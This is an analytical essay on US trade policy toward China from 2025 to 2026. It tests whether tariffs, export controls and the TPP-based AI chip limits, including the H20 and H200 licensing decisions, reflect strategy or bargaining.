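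Biden's trade officials shared the diagnosis. The Alliance for American Manufacturing's *U.S. Trade Representative Calls China the "World's Leading Offender"* describes a USTR report, issued early in Biden's term, which warned that support under Made in China 2025 was creating severe excess capacity well beyond steel and aluminium. In September 2024, after its four-year review, USTR raised the tariffs on a short list of goods:

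| Chinese goods | Old rate | New rate | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | 25% | 100% | September 2024 |
| Solar cells | 25% | 50% | September 2024 |
| Batteries for electric vehicles | 7.5% | 25% | September 2024 |
| Semiconductors | 25% | 50% | January 2025 |

The affected imports also included steel, some minerals, port cranes and medical supplies. The White House valued the total at about $18 billion a year, a small part of US imports from China. Americans were buying very few Chinese electric cars, and the tariff on them was meant to keep that trade from growing.

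Biden's tariff increases pass the first test most clearly. They raised the rate on industries that Beijing supports but not on toys or furniture. Biden was not negotiating a purchase deal in which he could have traded them away. He announced them six months before an election in which Michigan, a car-making state, mattered a great deal, which gave him a domestic motive but not a bargaining one. The 2025 truce reduced other tariffs but left these increases in place.

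### The formula of April 2025

The tariffs Trump announced on April 2, 2025, came from a formula. The administration called them reciprocal and presented them as a response to each country's trade barriers, but it did not add up any barriers. It calculated

*τ* = (*m* − *x*) / (*ε* × *φ* × *m*)

where *m* is US goods imports from a country, *x* is US goods exports to it, *ε* measures how strongly imports respond to prices, and *φ* is the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices. The administration set *ε* at 4 and *φ* at 0.25. These multiply to 1 and drop out, so *τ* is simply the trade deficit divided by imports. Trump then halved the result and set a minimum of 10%.

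In 2024 the United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China and exported about $144 billion, leaving a deficit of $295 billion. That deficit was 67% of imports, and half of that percentage gives China's tariff rate of about 34%. Imports from Taiwan were about $116 billion and the deficit was about $74 billion, or 64% of imports, which gives a rate of 32%. China's rate was therefore only two points higher than that of Taiwan, a US partner whose largest sales to America include the chips and servers that American AI companies want. Vietnam's rate was 46%.

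The formula does not include subsidies. They can affect the result by increasing exports to the United States, but so can low wages, American tastes or a boom in data centres. If Beijing had abolished every subsidy on April 1, 2025, the tariff rate announced the next day would have been the same.

Economists criticised the calculation as well as the idea. The administration cited research by Brent Neiman of the University of Chicago, who replied that it had used the wrong number for *φ*. His work had found that a tariff raises the price importers pay by nearly its full amount. With *φ* at 0.95, the divisor becomes 3.8 instead of 1. China's 67% falls to about 18%, and half of that is 9%, so China would have received the 10% minimum. Other critics pointed out that the formula left out services, which the United States exports in large amounts, and that countries with which it had a trade surplus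 still received a 10% tariff. The formula gave the European Union a 20% tariff, although EU tariffs on American goods average about 3%.

The formula stopped mattering for China within a week, when Trump responded to Chinese retaliation by raising the tariff to 125%. The exemptions mattered more than the formula. Trump had left chips out from the start, and on April 11 he also exempted smartphones, computers, servers and chipmaking equipment. Chinese toys and clothes then faced the full 125%, while laptops and servers, which come from an industry Beijing favours, did not.

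A tariff that is highest on toys and exempts electronics is nearly the opposite of what the strategy reading predicts, though there were sensible reasons for the exemption. American data centres need servers, and the administration was preparing a separate Section 232 tariff on chips. Chinese chips were also still subject to the 50% tariff from Biden's increase.

### Older-generation chips and solar panels

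Trump's officials have also brought cases against particular industries. USTR had already opened one on older-generation Chinese chips in December 2024, in Biden's last weeks in office. These chips lack the computing power for advanced AI, but cars, medical devices, weapons and household appliances use them in large numbers. If China subsidised enough factories to drive other producers out of business, it could cut off chips that almost every manufacturer needs.

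In December 2025 USTR found that China was targeting the chip industry for dominance and that its practices were unreasonable. This finding fits the strategy reading very closely. USTR then set the new tariff at 0% for 18 months. The tariff will rise on June 23, 2027, to a rate that USTR will announce at least 30 days beforehand.

A delay could give American manufacturers time to find other suppliers. Biden phased in some of his increases for that reason, but he published the rates in advance. An unannounced rate gives companies little to plan on and is more useful in negotiations with Beijing. USTR chose it less than two months after the truce began. The decision therefore supports the bargaining reading, though USTR could still prove that wrong by setting a high rate in 2027.

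The solar tariffs are better evidence for a plan, because Trump imposed them during the truce on an industry at the centre of China's own plans. In August 2026 he ordered Section 232 tariffs on polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, and on products made from it. China makes most of the world's supply. According to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), the tariffs began on December 4, at 15% of the value for most countries, with a further charge of $0.38 per watt on finished panels. The per-watt charge alone comes to $152 on a 400-watt Chinese panel. The tariffs also apply to panels from other countries, so Chinese companies cannot avoid them simply by moving assembly to South-East Asia.

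### The excess-capacity findings of November 2026

The broadest US case against industrial policy began in March 2026, a month after the Supreme Court ended the IEEPA tariffs. On November 25, USTR (2026) announced that 14 economies had unreasonable practices related to excess manufacturing capacity and that these practices burden US commerce. It published a report on each economy. USTR also investigated Mexico and Norway but has not yet made a finding on either.

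VOA Chinese (2026) reports that USTR identified nine Chinese practices. They include:

- industrial planning with targets
- large-scale support for manufacturers
- help for state-owned companies on non-commercial terms
- forced technology transfer and theft of intellectual property
- weak protection of workers, including forced labour
- weak enforcement of environmental rules
- financial controls and monetary policies that favour producers
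- encouragement of new capacity in third countries

USTR named 22 sectors in which it considers the effects especially strong. Many of them, such as robots, chips, ships, railways and medical devices, appear in Made in China 2025, but others, such as paper, glass and tyres, do not.

The finding depends partly on how USTR identifies excess capacity. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026), the notice that opened the case, estimates that the world's factories run at 75.0% to 75.9% of capacity and compares this with a healthy rate of about 80%. In Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is "Structural Excess Capacity"?* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn traces the 80% to studies of the steel industry. Steelmakers have very high fixed costs and need to keep their furnaces busy, so the same rate may not suit an industry such as furniture.

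Lincicome (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, also disputes the benchmark and adds that comparisons between economies are unreliable because governments measure capacity differently. American factories also ran below 80% in 2024 and 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. The measure can also miss the problem it is meant to detect. If a solar factory can make 1,000 panels a day, makes all 1,000, and sells 300 of them abroad at a loss, it is running at 100%. USTR needs direct evidence of subsidies to support a finding about them.

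That evidence was thin in March. Global Trade Alert, a group that monitors trade policy and whose analysis Chinn reproduces, counted 33 signs of excess capacity in the notice but only seven specific government policies. For ten of the 16 economies, USTR listed signs but no cause. A year earlier, in its annual survey of trade barriers, USTR had discussed overcapacity only in China and Indonesia. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Section 301 Excess Capacity Investigation Needs Less Madness, More Method* (2026) objected on legal grounds that Section 301 requires a foreign "act, policy, or practice", whereas a trade surplus is an outcome. USTR tried to supply the missing evidence in its November reports on each economy.

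Much of the criticism of the case came from people who want a tough policy towards China. ITIF's *Comments to USTR Regarding Section 301 Investigations of Structural Excess Capacity* (2026) asked why USTR had included Bangladesh and Cambodia, which mostly sell garments to the United States. It also noted that India and Indonesia run a goods deficit with the rest of the world, so they do not have excess capacity even by USTR's definition. Kilcrease and Gertz, of CNAS, told USTR that China's excess capacity is categorically different from other countries' in scale and scope, and that the tariffs should concentrate on it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026) accepted that China's practices are a problem but called total overcapacity a poor proxy for unfair competition. It proposed sector-specific duties to offset the subsidies, together with allied action.

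These objections weaken the claim that the whole exercise is a response to China's industrial policy, since a government mainly worried about Chinese batteries and robots would have little reason to investigate Norway. They hardly affect the finding on China, for which USTR has years of evidence.

### The rate China would pay

USTR proposed these maximum rates:

| Economy | Maximum rate | With a trade agreement |
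|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 35% | 20% |
| India | 25% | 17% |
| China | 20% | – |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% |
| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% | – |
| European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | 15% | – |

The 20% rate on Chinese goods has exceptions. Newsroom America, drawing on a summary by the freight company Flexport, reports that goods in one annex would face at most 10% and goods in another would be exempt. The 20% includes the 12.5% forced-labour tariff that Chinese goods have faced since July, so most goods would owe up to 7.5 percentage points more than they do now.

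Press reports disagree about what a 40% figure means. AiSeek's *USTR finds manufacturing practices in 14 economies unreasonable under Section 301* (2026), a news digest, gives it as China's rate if talks fail. VOA Chinese describes it as a total that some products would exceed once the new tariff is added to older ones. The proposed rates support VOA's version. USTR proposed separate rates with and without an agreement for Vietnam, India and Singapore, but only one ceiling, 20%, for most Chinese goods. VOA also reports that USTR could raise China's rate depending on the talks, but the proposal does not include a 40% rate.

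The total is a simple sum. The next table leaves out ordinary duties and assumes that neither annex nor any other exemption applies to the product.

| Chinese goods | Tariff from the 2018–2024 cases | With the proposed 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 50% | 70% |
| Industrial machinery | 25% | 45% |
| Furniture | 25% | 45% |
| Clothing | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| Toys | 0% | 20% |

The new tariff adds 20 points to both chips and toys, so the whole gap between them comes from the older tariffs. The older tariffs also explain how Almazora (2026), in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*, could write that China faces the steepest rates when Vietnam's proposed ceiling is higher. Once they are included, China's total is higher for machinery, but tariffs could reach 35% on a Vietnamese shirt and 27.5% on a Chinese one. Vietnam's higher rate on shirts could make sense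 if USTR wanted to target Chinese companies that have moved there. But Vietnam can lower its rate to 20% by signing a trade agreement, whether or not those companies leave.

The exemptions are further evidence of bargaining. The exempt annex covers goods on the American side of the "30-for-30" lists, which the two governments drew up for tariff reductions through their joint Board of Trade. If the tariffs followed a strategy, USTR would exempt goods that receive little Chinese support or that Americans cannot buy elsewhere. Some of the exempt goods may well fit that description, but USTR exempted them because they are on a negotiated list.

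### Where the 20% came from

Three months before USTR announced its findings, Bloomberg reported that the administration planned a 7.5% overcapacity tariff on China. Ruberry (2026), summarising the report for Semafor in *US tariffs target Chinese 'overcapacity'*, wrote that the tariff would keep US duties near 20%, a level Beijing had signalled was consistent with the trade deal, and that Washington hoped this would avoid reprisals. Supply Chain Dive had already reported the proposed forced-labour rate of 12.5%, and the two rates add up to exactly 20%.

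The report relied on unnamed officials, who expected the tariff before a summit in September. USTR instead proposed it in late November, after another meeting between the two presidents, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The report was right about the rate, however. Greer described 20% as an "agreement rate" for many Chinese products, according to VOA Chinese, and it equals the rate in the October 2025 truce.

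An independent study of Chinese subsidies would be very unlikely to arrive at that number by chance. The truce rate combined a 10% tariff over fentanyl with the 10% that remained of the April 2025 tariffs, and neither had anything to do with subsidies. USTR has kept the total but changed its legal basis.

Defenders of the strategy reading can reasonably argue that Washington negotiated the tariff's level but still wants the tariff to last. Section 301 does not require a tariff equal to the subsidy, and a government with a long-term plan might choose the highest rate that would not provoke China into cutting off rare earths again. Analysts in The Star's *Could potential US tariffs put the US-China trade truce at risk?* (2026) thought the truce would probably survive if the new duties stayed within 20%.

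That answer explains the average rate better than it explains why the rate is flat. USTR had just named the sectors where it thought the damage was greatest, so it could have charged more on batteries and robots and less on toys while keeping the average at 20%. For Trump's second term, the first test mostly supports the bargaining explanation, although the tariffs on solar products and the decision to keep Biden's increases are evidence for strategy.

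### The dispute over the remedy

USTR's case does not depend on the source of the number. Greer argues that leaders including Biden, Xi and Emmanuel Macron have recognised the threat from overcapacity since 2016, and that declarations at the G7, the G20 and the World Trade Organization have changed little. If talking has failed, a tariff at least protects American factories from the surplus. At a four-day hearing in May with nearly 150 witnesses, manufacturers asked for higher tariffs while farm groups and companies that rely on imports urged caution, Lawder reported. USTR publicised support from trade and industry groups on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (2026).

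China's commerce ministry calls overcapacity a pretext for tariffs, as China Daily's *China opposes possible US tariffs over so-called 'overcapacity'* (2026) reported in August. The history of the 20% rate gives that claim some support, but the ministry has a weaker case for dismissing overcapacity itself, because Beijing is campaigning against "involution", its term for ruinous price competition in industries such as solar panels and electric cars.

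*USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (Gundermann, CSIS, 2026) objects that the proposed tariffs will hurt US efforts to solve global excess capacity. An older CSIS essay, *U.S. Steel and Aluminum Tariffs Won't Solve the Chinese Dumping Problem*, explains that such tariffs can backfire because they raise costs for American companies that buy the goods and strain relations with the partners whose help Washington needs to change China's policies. A US tariff also does not close Chinese factories. A factory that still has state support can sell the solar panels Americans no longer buy to Europe or Brazil at a lower price.

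The objection is strongest if the goal is to change China. If the goal is only to keep American factories open, a tariff can work even when the surplus goes elsewhere, provided that companies expect the tariff to last. USTR will take written comments until January 5, 2027, and begin hearings on January 25, so it can still set different rates for different industries before the tariff takes effect.

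## Second test: whether export controls are traded for other concessions

Suppose the United States blocks sales of a machine to China because the Chinese army could use it to build better missiles. If that is the real reason, the government should refuse to lift the control in exchange for a Chinese promise to buy soybeans, since the promise does not change what the machine can do. If it imposed the control to gain leverage, it should accept a good enough offer, because the control is useful only once China makes a concession to have it removed.

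Some trades are compatible with a security policy. If China let inspectors confirm that the machine was in a civilian factory, the United States could approve the sale in good faith, because that concession would reduce the danger. The test therefore depends on each control's stated reason, what the United States received for lifting it, and whether the danger had changed by then.

CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* overstates how consistently Washington used to respect this distinction. It argues that the US changed controls when an adversary behaved differently, technology reduced a risk or a new threat appeared, and never used them as bargaining chips. But in 2018 Trump lifted a ban on supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken US export rules on Iran, after Xi asked him to look into the case and the company agreed to a $1 billion fine. In November 2023 Biden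 took a Chinese police forensics institute off the Entity List to get Beijing's help against fentanyl, although BIS had listed it over abuses in Xinjiang.

The forensics institute was a small exception in Biden's record. He tightened the chip controls in 2023 and again in 2024 and did not trade them for anything. According to CSIS, the number of Chinese companies added to the Entity List rose from about ten a year between 2014 and 2018 to 264 in 2024, many of them for helping Russia evade sanctions. His record fits the strategy reading well. Trump's second term is harder to judge, because by then China had found a way to threaten the US in return.

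### Why rare earths gave Beijing leverage

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets stay strong at high temperatures. Manufacturers put such magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

Manufacturers use only small amounts of rare earths, but they often have no quick substitute. A carmaker that cannot get a $20 magnet cannot finish a $40,000 car, whereas a tariff would only have made the magnet more expensive. Other countries have rare-earth ore, but they need years to build mines and refineries.

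China had also prepared the legal tools, passing an export control law in 2020 that was closely modelled on the American system. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium, germanium and graphite. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's new tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country. The resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

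Licensing suits a negotiator better than a ban because officials can approve enough shipments to keep foreign factories running, and slow approvals when talks go badly, without announcing anything.

### The software and ethane letters

The two governments agreed to a first truce in Geneva in May 2025. China agreed to "eliminate retaliation", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on those talks. Within days the Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and China then stopped its rare-earth exports entirely, by CSIS's account.

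Washington answered with export controls of its own. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence to sell a certain product to a certain country. BIS does not have to publish a rule first. It used such letters to restrict two products:

- electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out the circuits of a chip
- ethane, a gas that chemical plants turn into plastics

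The administration also suspended licences it had already granted for machine tools and aviation equipment. In June, China agreed to license rare earths again, and the United States agreed to lift the new controls and allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. The United States also promised, at least implicitly, not to add further controls on China.

The ethane control is the best evidence in the exchange that Washington used export controls to bargain. CSIS saw no clear connection between ethane and national security. The control makes sense only as a way to hurt Chinese plastics makers until Beijing gave way.

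Design software is a more awkward case, because restricting it could have served the same aim as Biden's chip controls. Chinese access to the software was no less dangerous in June than in May, so the administration either gave up a security measure in exchange for magnets or had never regarded the restriction as one.

The administration's defenders could call both letters ordinary retaliation, meant to restore the position before April. That is a fair account of the motive, but it is also the bargaining interpretation. The software letters, adopted for leverage, also had a lasting downside because they spurred China's industrial policy. They were in force for only a few weeks, but Beijing moved funding to Chinese design-software companies, and its sense of urgency remained after the letters ended.

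### The subsidiaries rule and the truce

In late September 2025 BIS issued the "Affiliates Rule", which extended its blacklists to subsidiaries. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often buy American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if listed companies together own at least half of the customer. For example, a chip-testing firm falls under the rule if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%.

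Closing this loophole was a believable security purpose, which the ethane letters lacked.

China responded within two weeks with the widest controls it had yet announced. They covered five more rare earths, as well as processing equipment and technology. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that they also covered some industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology. Beijing claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, so a German company might have needed its permission to sell a magnet to an American customer. Washington had long claimed similar authority over chips made using American technology. China also included its own 50% ownership rule.

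Trump and Xi suspended both sets of measures at Busan. Besides the yearly soybean purchases from 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the truce lists further Chinese promises:

- to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite
- to stop shipping certain fentanyl ingredients to North America
- to drop its retaliatory tariffs and its investigations of American chip companies
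- to buy a first 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025

The White House did not say which American concessions were made in return for which Chinese ones, so nobody can show that it gave up the subsidiaries rule for soybeans. A more generous interpretation is that each government suspended an export control in return for the other doing the same. Even so, the danger BIS had identified remained, because blacklisted companies could keep buying through their subsidiaries.

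| US control | Danger it addressed | What the US received | Had the danger changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters on chip-design software | Chinese design of advanced chips | Rare-earth licences | No reported change |
| Letters on ethane | None that CSIS could see | Rare-earth licences | – |
| Subsidiaries rule | Purchases by blacklisted companies through subsidiaries | Suspension of China's October controls, as part of the truce | BIS cited no change |

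The subsidiaries rule remains suspended until the truce ends on January 10, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no security reason for the latest extension, and BIS did not consider the public comments it had received on the rule. BIS has not repealed the rule, so the licence requirement will return in January unless it acts again.

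The truce also affected export controls it did not cover. According to CSIS, the administration in effect paused every export control action that might seem to affect China. This goes further than trading one rule for another, because officials who found a new danger would have had to wait to act on it. The pause had ended by November 15, 2026, when BIS announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The timing suggests that a smooth summit was not the president's only concern.

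China has been more careful about which controls it trades. It has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, 2027, but still bans exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). It also still required exporters to apply for licences when it suspended an export ban on 16 American companies and other organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

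The published truce terms do not change US controls on chipmaking equipment, so the United States, too, has controls it did not trade. This would be strong evidence of strategy if China had made a good offer in return for easing them, but the terms do not show whether it did.

### What China promised and delivered in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and the meetings show what Washington wanted in return for its restraint. At the Beijing summit in May, China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It also promised to buy at least $17 billion of farm goods a year through 2028, prorated for 2026, on top of its soybean commitments. The two governments set up a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", which suggests they meant to keep some products out of the bargaining.

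On rare earths, the White House said China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. This wording sets no quantity or date. China's commerce ministry did not mention rare earths in its own statement, and a foreign ministry spokesman, when asked, said only that China was committed to stable supply chains, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, called the purchases comparatively straightforward and rare earths "the real test case".

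The supply was still unreliable in September. Some Chinese suppliers were refusing American orders because they feared trouble with Beijing, according to *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (Smith, 2026). China shipped 512 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to the United States in August, 20% less than in July.

Xi came to Washington later that month. Besides extending the truce, the governments agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also lists talks on AI risks and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo, but nothing on rare earths. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported that China agreed to import American coal in 2027 and 2028.

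In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention farm purchases, rare earths or the truce. By then the record was uneven:

| Chinese promise | Where | Record by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million tonnes of soybeans in 2026 | Busan | On track |
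| Other farm goods at a rate of $17 billion a year | Beijing | Only a fraction bought |
| Freer exports of rare earths | Busan and Beijing | US imports nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions |

The first two results come from AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of CSIS calculated the third, which Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026) reported.

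Even if China bought all the farm goods it promised to, American farmers would mostly be regaining sales they lost in the trade war. US farm exports to China fell by 65.7% in 2025, to $8.4 billion, according to Geo News' *China to buy at least $17bn in US agricultural products annually*, which implies they were worth about $24 billion in 2024.

The slow delivery may be deliberate. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep a promise "step by step" rather than all at once. If Washington becomes tougher, China can withhold whatever it has not yet delivered. The United States has kept some leverage in the same way, by extending the suspension of the subsidiaries rule for only two months.

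The American demands are better evidence than the delays. Before Shenzhen, Washington wanted more farm purchases, easier access to rare earths and the release of two detained Americans, AsiaOne reported. None of these concessions would reduce Chinese subsidies or make it safer to sell goods to a blacklisted company's subsidiary.

### Whether yielding was prudent

Even a government with a firm plan might give up a lesser control to maintain its supply of rare earths, and the truce partly fits that description. American missile makers and carmakers both needed the metals, so there were security interests on both sides of the trade. The administration gave up a rule that was barely a month old and kept the older controls on chipmaking equipment.

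This defence is persuasive for the subsidiaries rule. It is less persuasive for the software and ethane letters, since the ethane control protected nothing of strategic value. It also fits poorly with Trump's request in Shenzhen, because a government trying to gain time for its magnet users should press China on rare earths before soybeans.

It is also uncertain how much time the truce has gained. August's magnet shipments were only 13% below those of a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), so American manufacturers were still getting many finished magnets. But August 2025 is a poor baseline because China's licensing had already begun by then. Companies can hardly stockpile the metals themselves while imports are down by nearly three-quarters.

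The truce has not removed the threat either. China's licensing system of April 2025 remains in force, although China promised general licences at Busan. In January 2026 China also put new export controls on Japan, where companies process rare earths for American defence, car and chip manufacturers. In the first two months, Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78%, according to CSIS.

Washington has used some of the time to look for other suppliers. Baskaran counts more than 40 agreements on critical minerals in Trump's second term. Most are not legally binding, though she says they are meant to create the conditions for public and private investment.

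The prudence argument also tends to leave out a drawback of the policy. Each time Beijing gets a US control lifted by threatening to cut off supplies, it has more reason to make another threat. CSIS adds that allies become less willing to copy American controls, because Washington may trade its own away and leave allied companies with the losses.

In Trump's second term, the ethane and software letters are clear evidence for the bargaining reading. The suspension of the subsidiaries rule is only moderate evidence for it, because the rare-earth threat is a good alternative explanation. That assessment could change on January 10. If BIS let the rule return while China was offering purchases to keep it suspended, that would be the best evidence yet from this test for the strategy reading. If BIS extended the suspension again in exchange for farm goods, the decision would be hard to defend as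 prudence.

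## Third test: whether the limit on AI chips for China is held or sold

The US limit on AI chips for China is numerical, so outsiders can see when it changes and by how much. The test is whether the changes are better explained by published technical reasons or by offers of money and goodwill.

### How the limit works

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). AI models consist mostly of very large tables of numbers, and a chip runs them by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. The formula is

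TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and the bit length is the number of binary digits it uses for each value. The 2 is there because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest result. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832.

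The chipmakers' published speeds give these figures:

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 140,000 |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because Nvidia improved only its memory.

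Under the first limit, set in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS assumed that AI capability came from raw processing power and the ability to connect large numbers of chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with connections slowed to below the 600-gigabyte threshold. Its TPP was still more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposes such sales.

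In October 2023 a second rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) removed the condition on connection speed. It also took account of a chip's TPP per square millimetre, to stop companies from avoiding the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained that exporters had to notify BIS before selling some chips just below the main limit. This requirement began at a TPP of 2,400 for most large chips. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

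The H20 also exposed a weakness in TPP as a measure. It has 15% of the H100's computing power but reads data from its memory faster. Memory speed matters more for running a model than for training one, because a chip running a model has to fetch much of it from memory for every word it produces. A chip with a low TPP can therefore still be very useful to a company with millions of users.

Biden's last measure tried to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, applied its licence requirement worldwide but put countries into three tiers, with the fewest restrictions for close allies (Cleary Gottlieb, 2025). It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who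 copied them could run the model elsewhere. The Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA (2025), complained that Biden's officials had written the rule in their final days without formally consulting the industry, and said it could undermine American leadership.

Every change Biden made to the chip limit tightened it or closed a way around it, and none involved a payment. This test clearly favours the strategy reading for his administration.

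### From the H20 ban to the H200 sales

Trump at first restricted chip sales to China more tightly than Biden had. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, according to Alpha Spread, an investment site, citing Nvidia's earnings call.

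The ban lasted about three months. The administration gave it up as part of the settlement over rare earths, and in August it made the new licences conditional on a 15% share of the revenue. The H20's usefulness in a supercomputer had not changed since April. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia still left the chip out of its sales forecast that month, though it thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if the political problems were resolved.

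In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's computing power and more than three times the TPP at which the 2022 and 2023 limits applied. BIS put the decision into a regulation five weeks or so later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

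- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Sales to China do not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- Shipments of the product to China are no more than half of its shipments to US customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from each shipment.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that blacklisted organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

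Some of the rule's terms are what a planner would want. The volume condition should prevent China from receiving more H200s than American companies do, and the limit on memory speed addresses the weakness the H20 exposed. The rule also does not ease the limits on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia had been asking since at least August 2025 to sell a modified Blackwell to China, and the administration already had a model for taking a share of the revenue. If it had wanted only money, it could have approved those sales too.

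The limits themselves are harder to defend. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,920 and a memory speed of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, so both limits are just above the specifications of a product AMD was already selling. BIS gives American technological superiority as the general aim but offers no finding that chips of this class had become less useful to the Chinese military. Officials seem to have chosen the products first and then written limits to fit them.

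### How the 25% tariff fits in

The administration collects its share of H200 sales through a tariff. On January 14, 2026, one day before the licensing rule took effect, Trump used Section 232 to put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. The order exempts chips that American data centres import for their own use.

The two measures work together. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's H200s, but the case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, and the tests must also take place there. An H200 for a Chinese customer therefore goes through the United States instead of straight to China. When it enters, Customs collects a tariff of 25% of its declared value, which would be $7,500 on a chip declared at $30,000. The chip leaves after the laboratory has finished with the batch.

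This makes the January rule hard to score. It is a published technical rule, as the strategy reading predicts, but it put into effect a sale whose price Trump had already announced. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank in Washington, writes that export controls have become "conditional and administratively dense", and that the US signals several aims without committing to any of them.

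### Licences, deliveries and Beijing's response

The United States has approved far more chips than China has received. By May 2026 BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the number of H200s shipped to China so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that the approved buyers by then also included a unit of ZTE.

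The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US government had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, so each had received about a tenth of its allowance.

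Beijing was responsible for most of the gap. It introduced its own case-by-case import licences, which James (2026) describes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. It also wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, to leave room for Chinese chipmakers. But the January rule keeps the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that want the chips in a third country. That leaves Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China but which has its own customs system. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

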